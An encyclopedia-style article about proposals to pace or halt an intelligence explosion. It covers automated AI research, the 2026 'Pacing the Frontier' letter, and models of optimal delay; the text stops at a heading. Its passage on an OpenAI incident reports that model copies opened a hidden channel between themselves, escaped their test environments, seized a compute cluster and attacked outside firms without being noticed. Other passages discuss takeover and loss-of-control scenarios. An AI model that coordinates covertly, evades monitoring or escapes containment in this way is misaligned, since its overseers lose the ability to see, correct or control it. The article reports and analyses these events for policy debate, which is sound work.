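# Proposals to deliberately pace or halt an intelligence explosion

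## What an intelligence explosion is and what slowing one means

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965, predicting that once people had invented an "ultraintelligent machine", human intelligence would fall far behind. The idea remained a thought experiment until the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models to do parts of their research. By 2026, executives and employees of those companies, outside researchers and some governments were discussing how to slow or stop the process. Their proposals range from a waiting period inside a single company to a treaty among states.

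### The feedback loop

The feedback loop begins when a company trains a model and puts it to work on the company's own AI research, alongside the staff or in their place. The model suggests changes to the training method, writes the code to try them, runs small experiments and interprets the results. Many of the changes fail, but those that succeed go into the next training run, which produces a model that is better at many things, including AI research. The company then gives the research to the new model, which finds the next batch of improvements faster than its predecessor could have.

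The number of automated researchers matters as well as their skill, since a company with one model that can do a researcher's job can run as many copies as its chips allow. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can handle the whole research cycle, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

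Better models come partly from more computing power. A developer can buy more chips, or hardware engineers can design chips that do more for the same money. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text, but with the extra computing power GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working code. The rest of the progress comes from software, which here means everything except the chips: the model's structure, the training algorithm, the data, and the tools built around the finished model. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at the same level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. Tom Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, guessed that software had driven about half of all AI progress over the preceding five years.

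A software-driven explosion comes from better algorithms running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Making more chips depends on factories and power stations that take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on the chips a company already owns. How far limits on chips could hold back a software-driven explosion is disputed.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose the chips stay fixed and every doubling in software quality doubles the amount of research the AI systems do in a month. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling of quality takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the next two take about eight and a half months and six months, and the intervals keep shrinking. If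 *r* is one half, the first three doublings take twelve, twenty-four and forty-eight months, so there is no explosion even though AI is doing all the research.

Eth and Davidson compared the past rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. This evidence is indirect, because researchers in those years also had more and more chips to experiment on, and some of the improvement attributed to their effort may have come from the hardware. Eth and Davidson judge that the need for chips and the months it takes to train each new model would slow the loop but not necessarily prevent an explosion. Experiments and training runs have also come to need less compute as algorithms have improved.

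### Partial and full automation

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones. It is "full" only when people no longer direct the steps. Until then, the work people still do limits the overall speed, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only ten times faster.

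By late 2026 automation was extensive but still partial. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On a standing test in which a model rewrites training code to make it run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a fifty-twofold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated in November that the company was improving its models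 on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, as Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

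According to Anthropic, people still contribute mainly judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In one experiment, the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

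A more direct test of judgement used 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was told how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the human's choice was better. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The trend is more informative than the win rates themselves, because Anthropic had selected moments when the human went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the human's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

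Besides lacking judgement, AI agents cannot yet reliably complete research tasks on their own. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in the company's November figures, which Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models).

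A reasonable objection is that choosing what to work on is the part of research that matters, so automating the rest would produce a very good assistant but no explosion. Anthropic replies that field-changing ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that models now do well. If that is right, progress could keep accelerating for some time with people still nominally in charge of its direction. With full recursive self-improvement, human direction would no longer limit progress, and its speed would depend on the supply of computing power and how efficiently AI systems used it.

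### Where a slowdown can act

Someone could slow the loop at five points. Limits on chips reduce the computing power available for everything else. Limits on research work reduce how many experiments a company runs, or how much of the work it gives to AI. Limits on training stop the company from making the next model. Limits on internal use let the company train a model but not, for a time, use it to develop the next one. Limits on release keep the model from the public.

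Release is the easiest of these for outsiders to see, but it has the least to do with the loop, because a company can withhold a model from every customer and still run thousands of copies of it on its own research. Eth and Davidson conclude that to keep track of a software-driven explosion, outsiders would have to monitor companies' research progress and evaluate the most powerful systems they use internally.

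People in this debate use several words for slowing down, often loosely. Their main senses are these:

| Term | Meaning | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Delaying the date at which AI of a given ability arrives, without stopping all progress | Mostly research work and internal use; sometimes the timing of training or release |
| Pause | A temporary stop to a defined activity | Usually the training of more capable models; sometimes internal use or release |
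| Halt | A stop with no fixed end date | Training and research work, with control of chips as a likely means of enforcement |
| Prohibition | A legal ban on building a defined kind of system, which may lapse once stated conditions hold | Any training or research that would produce such a system |

The categories in the table overlap. A pause is in practice a halt if nobody knows how to meet the condition for ending it, and a series of short pauses, one after each new model, is a way of pacing. The choice of word also matters politically. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing but says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

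### From a six-month pause to an option to slow

The public argument grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce.

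In the terms above, this pause would have applied only to training. Research on making existing systems safer and more reliable was to continue, and the institute specified that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. The text contains nothing about AI systems doing AI research. It was aimed at ever-larger models and the race to build them, and the harms it lists include propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, but the pause did not happen.

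Some later proposals went further. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control, drafted a treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper holds that nothing less than a halt is an acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover.

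The debate developed differently within the companies, where automated research drove it. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop development of the most capable models. It expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company could begin immediately but would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change which company led.

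The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed on 28 July 2026, with 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks only that Washington back joint work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions that would let them "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers argue that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist.

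The signers do not ask for an immediate pause, or for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. Because the request is narrow, people who agree on little else could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy wrote that they did not favour stopping at all.

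The letter is good evidence of alarm among senior people but little evidence of what the typical employee thinks. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

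Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the wording "softpedaling" and objected in particular to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain machines once they were improving themselves in earnest. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signers. The signers left the hardest terms unsettled, proposing nothing on what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate. Anthropic had written in June that a credible pause has to specify all three.

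## Deciding whether to slow down at all

Nobody needs a trigger for a slowdown that is not worth having. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter contains little argument on that point, but its supporters and the researchers who examined it have since filled in the case, which rests on three premises:

1. AI capabilities may improve faster than people can align AI systems (get them to pursue the goals their developers intend), secure them and adapt institutions to them.
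2. People can turn extra time into safety.
3. Developers and governments can obtain that time.

If all three premises are true, and the added safety outweighs the drawbacks of delay, developers should slow down. Some critics reject the first premise because they do not expect an intelligence explosion. Others accept it but argue that slowing down would raise the total risk.

### How people could fall behind

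Until now, human research has been slow enough to leave months between leading models. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), calls these gaps buffers. Researchers use them to find out what a new model can do and to write harder tests, and everyone else uses them to patch software. Fully automated research would remove them. Hammond expects that at least once a day, models would make a jump in ability that recently took three to six months. That is a guess. Hammond also offered a straight-line projection of a new leading model roughly every day by January 2027, which looks far off in early December.

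Davidson worked through a less extreme case in 2023. Training algorithms had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If automated research made software progress ten times faster, one year would bring four orders of magnitude, roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from a system that could already do all the work of a leading laboratory's researchers. Davidson worried that this might happen just as dangerous new abilities appeared and the alignment methods that had worked on weaker systems stopped working. Legislatures would have even less time to react. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the slowness of political institutions by comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

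Automated research could increase danger by making risks arrive sooner and by reducing human oversight, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. Speed matters most where defence is slow. A company can patch its software before attackers get hold of a new model, but there is no equivalent way to protect the human body against an engineered virus.

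Proponents' main example is an incident at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep copies of its unreleased models apart during training and testing. Fist and Khan write in an essay for Noah Smith's newsletter that the copies found a way to communicate, exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages, broke out of their test environments and took control of an OpenAI computing cluster. They then attacked several outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Mowshowitz, the shared channel had been open for months, and OpenAI noticed it only after the attack.

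The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei argues that a group of agents with the same goals and greater ability could have caused a catastrophe, and worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is a personal judgement. The incident is good evidence that supervision at a leading company had fallen behind its models while people still directed much of the research. It is weaker evidence that slowing down is the remedy, since OpenAI could have monitored its agents better without slowing down. Proponents reply that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar, milder incidents, and that companies racing each other have a constant incentive to spend on capabilities before monitoring.

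### What to do with the extra time

The second premise looked weak when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023. Amodei always objected to the idea by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

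By then Amodei had a different answer. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe, reproduce and try to correct, so researchers learn far more from a month of study now than they did in 2023. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, listed uses for the time, including developing better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, giving outside auditors practice at overseeing AI companies, automating alignment research, and preparing for biological attacks. Most of these require capable models, either to study or to do the work.

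But this reasoning will apply again later. If the models of 2026 are better to study than those of 2023, the models of 2028 will be better still, and a developer could always conclude that the useful time to slow down is later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom more or less accepts this. He suggests that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to human-level ability and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the real system. By then, however, the developer also has a dangerous system to contain.

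Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that nobody is that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and many years of slowdown. Anthropic's experiment with automated safety researchers partly supports both sides. AI can do a lot of safety research quickly when people can score the results, but it is not yet clear how much of that research will hold up on full-sized models.

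A pause can also increase risk if the time is wasted. A company that pauses with a dangerous model already on its servers has to guard it for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a formal model in which, if computing power stays constant, a pause that produces no new knowledge only adds exposure. Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that AI might help to remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, includes synthetic biology among these dangers and concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks.

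*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025), makes a broader version of this argument. If any risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe, and the paper finds that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth brings technical solutions sooner and makes societies richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. But the result concerns technology in general. The 2024 version specifies that the acceleration it favours is neutral between sectors, and it makes an exception for extreme policy failures. An intelligence explosion would speed up AI capabilities first, and most pacing proposals would slow those but not safety research.

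The objection that slowing down wastes time is therefore right about any slowdown, short or long, in which companies only postpone a release while their researchers carry on as before, or in which the test results would not change anyone's decisions. Fist and colleagues try to prevent this by defining pacing as moving resources. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, government would encourage companies to shift chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research, defences such as software patching, or useful applications of existing models.

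### A steeper climb after the pause

Even if the time is used well, a pause may leave an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Davidson estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models grew about fourfold a year. If a company stopped its research for a year while its stock of chips grew at that rate, it would restart with four times the computing power. If experiments had limited its progress, it could then do in three months what would have taken a year before the pause, and its safety staff would have a quarter of the time to examine each new model.

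Whether the faster climb is more dangerous depends on how risk varies with speed. If every month at a dangerous level of ability carries the same chance of disaster, crossing that level quickly is safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the exposure a pause adds equals the exposure it later saves if the pause starts 12.8 months into the takeoff, and starting later raises risk. The catch-up could add its own danger if risk rises more than proportionally with speed, so that halving the time for checks more than doubles the chance of missing something. That seems likely where people do the checking, because some investigations cannot be hurried, but it is an assumption rather than a measured result.

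A pause is most vulnerable to this problem if it stops research while chip factories keep running, then ends for everyone on the same day. The AI Futures Project has warned that this could happen after an international agreement. Slower but continuous research leaves less of a backlog. If an agreement also limited chips, the backlog would be mostly ideas. Moving chips from research to customers and applications does not help much, because a company can move them back.

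Overhang also makes a long pause easier to break. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates roughly how long a lagging party would need to catch up if it started racing again. In its model, this time falls from twelve months to under six after two years of full compliance, because computing power keeps growing.

### Who gains when careful developers slow down

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa rejects the third premise, that the time can be obtained at all. "It's literally impossible," he told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026), adding that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk did respond favourably when Amodei proposed pacing in September, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but a favourable response does not commit him to slowing down. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord says sceptics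 assume the dangers will stay as abstract as they are today. If progress is gradual, he argues, more capable systems will make the threat visible and agreement easier.

Without an agreement, a company that slows down loses influence as its rivals take its customers and then the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause of even half a year could therefore put the leader behind most of the field. This raises total risk if the company that pauses was more careful than the ones that overtake it and was using its position to make them more careful too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes both claims about Anthropic, arguing that competitors copy a successful company's safety practices more readily when it is in the lead. He concedes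 that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

When a company argues that the safest thing it can do is keep winning, its self-interest is a reason for some suspicion but doesn't make the argument false. A better reply is that continuing may be dangerous. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. If the next model could escape its developer's control, building it first is no advantage, and one company's decision to stop makes it easier for the others to stop. Irving acknowledges that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not think it was dangerous enough yet, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

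A developer that slows down alone may be displaced by those that don't, which is a reason to coordinate. If all the leading developers slow down by the same amount, none loses its place. An agreement among American companies alone would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind.

Restrictions can also push work to countries outside the agreement or into undeclared projects, and a limit on releases would push it out of public view within the same company. Companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan, and Hammond expects new models to be private by default once releases come fast enough. Hidden work under a slowdown should therefore be compared with the hidden work that would happen anyway.

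This objection succeeds only if a hidden project could get enough chips to keep up and would be less safe than the work it replaced. Ord thinks people dismiss possible checks too quickly, and mentions chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched reductions in computing power. If such checks fail, a long restriction becomes dangerous, because those who obey fall further behind those who hide. A waiting period of a few weeks gives a company much less reason to relocate than a long restriction does.

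### Who would have the power to slow AI

To stop AI research everywhere, someone must have the authority to inspect data centres and shut down projects for as long as the halt lasts. Whoever holds that authority can abuse it, for example by exempting a favoured company. Fist and colleagues address this danger in one of their five tests for near-term policy, which is that it should not set up a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

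Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the chief executive of the company that is currently winning and preparing to go public. Lifland would let government block both the release and the internal use of AI systems. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

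Proponents also argue that an unchecked explosion would concentrate power. The leading company would have AI systems far more capable than any available to the public or the state, which might give it an advantage in hacking and mass persuasion. Fist and Khan cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala using only money and public relations. Mowshowitz argues that a liberal order would not survive if nobody were in charge of systems that outperform people at almost everything.

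Either choice then concentrates power, and the objection holds if the enforcer's power would be broader or harder to take back than the alternative. That is quite possible with an open-ended worldwide ban, which requires permanent surveillance of computing power. It is much less likely with a law that expires, or with Hammond's preferred arrangement, an industry body with independent verifiers and a narrow exemption from competition law.

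### Benefits that arrive later

Bostrom argues for haste because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills people, including ageing. In his view, humanity is therefore more like a patient with severe heart disease, for whom both having and refusing an operation are dangerous, than like someone playing Russian roulette.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have an average of forty years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they have about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than forty as long as *x* is below about 97%.

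This figure depends heavily on how much success would extend life. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to sixty years, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, which few advocates of pacing propose.

A slowdown is best judged by considering what would change if superintelligence were launched a year later. Even on the generous assumption that it would prevent every death from its first day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths at 170,000 a day, or roughly three quarters of 1% of the people alive. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worth it if it reduces the chance of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. Bostrom's figure of forty remaining years of life implies a higher death rate, 2.5% a year, which would raise the required reduction to as much as 2.5 points.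 Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at something like 40%, while warning that the number changes daily. If the risk is that high, a year of work needs to remove only a small part of it to justify the delay. If the risk is half a percent, even eliminating it would not justify the delay on these grounds.

In Bostrom's models that allow for safety progress, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long delays are best only where the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The benefits lost by waiting are therefore mainly a reason to avoid open-ended halts and pauses that improve safety little.

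Bostrom deliberately leaves people not yet born out of his calculation, and notes that from an impersonal standpoint even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends the narrower focus on the grounds that people rarely consider the next billion years in other decisions, and that faster medicine and greater prosperity would help billions of people now. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper feared that readers would come away with a vague sense that acceleration is good, even though the calculation assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrower perspective all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more plausible view.

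Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a 2025 interview, he weighed such delayed benefits against dangers that could threaten civilisation. It is also uncertain how much a slowdown would delay medicine, because existing models have many uses that nobody has yet developed, and chips no longer used for capability research can be used for those. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

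### If no explosion is coming

Some critics think there is little to slow down. Giansiracusa regards the growing share of code that AI writes as a sign of a helpful tool rather than "a great leap", and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Others think the outside world already limits the pace of progress. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, and that people may be reluctant to be test subjects. This argument is persuasive for products that have to work in the physical world, but less so for AI research, much of which takes place on companies' own computers.

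The evidence so far does not settle the matter. In August, Fist and colleagues noted that an independent benchmark index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, but METR's uncertain November estimate for Anthropic pointed to one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that a software-driven intelligence explosion has perhaps a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but the two agreed that their estimates are not hugely different and that the world needs a plan either way. An explosion would not necessarily lead to losing control of AI, but a 10% chance of losing control within three years would be an extraordinary risk by the standards of any other industry.

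Doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen is a good reason not to stop research today, but it is little reason not to prepare, because a limit that applies only after automated research passes a stated threshold restricts nothing if the threshold is never reached. Preparation is also cheap by comparison. Fist and colleagues would give the US government's main AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly. They fear that if a crisis came before these preparations, frightened politicians would adopt a cruder measure, such as the recently proposed ban on new data centres, which would block medical and commercial uses of AI as well as the dangerous research.

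## Choosing how slow to go

Someone who has decided to slow down still has to choose by how much. Each extra month gives safety researchers time to learn, which lowers the risk from the more capable systems that follow. But it also leaves people exposed for longer to the systems that already exist, and postpones any benefits from later ones. Slowing further makes sense until another month would do more harm than good. Two formal models from 2026 are attempts to find that point, one for a company dividing up its chips and the other for humanity as a whole.

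### Dividing up a developer's computing power

A developer that wants to do more safety research has to take the chips from something else. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extends the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to ask where they should come from. A single company initially devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model covers a takeoff period that runs from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and by the end of the period better AI models have made research ten times faster for the same computing power.

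If the company halves the share of its chips used for capability research, progress slows by only about 30% at first. The total stock of chips keeps growing, so the company finishes only 4.1 months late.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Part of the risk builds up with every month spent at a given level of ability, because an AI system in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The rest comes with each gain in ability, however slowly the company makes it. A slowdown adds to the monthly part of the risk, so it helps only if safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of later risk by the same proportion, grows enough in the meantime.

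If the computing power for extra safety research comes from customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, so safety researchers have more time before each new level of ability and customers wait longer for better models. Gan measures both the reduced service and the delay in services lost to customers. The main results cap that loss at 11.5% of what customers would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and allow no capability to arrive more than twelve months late.

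Within those limits, the company can take enough computing power from customers to hold the safety share constant at nearly 15%, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51% for the same loss of service. Under that plan, more than a third of the computing power goes to safety at the start, and the share is back to 5% by the time the company is halfway to the final level of ability. Early safety work takes less service away from customers because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage, and it protects against almost all the risk still to come. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

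Both reductions come without slowing capability research, which keeps its full half of the computing power throughout. Letting the company cut that half as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Slowing down matters more if society will accept a larger loss of services. If that loss is capped at 69%, extra safety work that takes computing power only from customers leaves a 30% risk. Slowing research as well reduces the risk to 21% and delays no capability by more than three months.

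Whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or capability research depends partly on what happens to the research chips after the takeoff. If they can go straight to serving customers, finishing late sacrifices a lot, so customers should give up computing power first. If customers have no use for them, delay sacrifices little. Capability research also becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64% of the computing power, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan notes that in the first half of 2026 at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, but treating it as capability research's share implies that Anthropic should get its extra safety computing power by slowing that research.

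Gan had to assume how dangerous a takeoff would be and how well safety research works, so the model cannot show either. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as that, the longer exposure from slowing down would outweigh the extra learning. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff and that a regulator can see and enforce how one company uses its chips. The model includes rivals only through the twelve-month limit on delay. In practice, safety research can also improve capabilities. When Gan allowed for this, a regulator who had to fix the shares without knowing about the effect could end up with a risk 7 to 11 percentage points higher than an informed one.

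### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence asks how long to wait before launching it if waiting makes it safer. In the basic model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, against about 0.07% a year after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk over the next year outweighs those extra deaths. The best delay, which Bostrom calculates for a wide range of assumptions, therefore depends on both the initial risk and how quickly safety work reduces it:

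| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, slower safety progress justifies a longer delay only up to a point. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 3.9 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3%. If it removes a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. If it removes only 1% each year, the best choice is to launch at once and accept the full 50% risk, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

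The model counts only people alive today, and even if that limit is accepted, its advice is sensitive to disputable assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, discounting future years of life at 3% changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Adding the assumption that life after a successful launch would be twice as good changes the advice back to launching at once. The model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for choosing a launch date.

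It may be better to let test results determine the launch date than to fix it in advance. In a later version of the model, the developer does not know the initial risk but can run imperfect safety tests, launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing the work if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, at slightly higher risk. Bostrom points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

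### One year or many

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed partly because they have different aims. Amodei wants an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, whereas Lifland wants many years to make it very small.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough comparison of the two. A year's pause at the start of the takeoff cuts a 75% risk to 40%. If researchers kept learning at the same rate, Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 18% after two years and 8 or 9% after three. Two years would cut an initial risk of 25% to about 4%. A pause of a year or two could therefore remove most of the risk but still leave far more than Lifland would accept.

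Assuming a constant rate of learning is optimistic, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. At Bostrom's moderate rate of 10% a year, a decade would remove only about two thirds of the risk. Lifland is pessimistic about the rate and also sets a strict target.

The length of the slowdown also determines who has to take part. American companies together might manage about a year without losing their lead over China. Lifland thinks that lead is far too short for the slowdown needed, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research first and then negotiating. Research would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but also says that the right choices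 can make the risks very small. Lifland suspects that Amodei expects to achieve this mostly through a domestic slowdown. If so, Amodei must believe that safety research will progress much faster than Lifland expects.

The mathematician Olle Häggström would stop AI development altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the November essay he thought 85 was more accurate. The comparison fits if nobody can tell how close AI is to a dangerous level of ability. It also assumes that understanding would improve during a halt, whereas Amodei thinks researchers learn most from capable models.

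### Early or late

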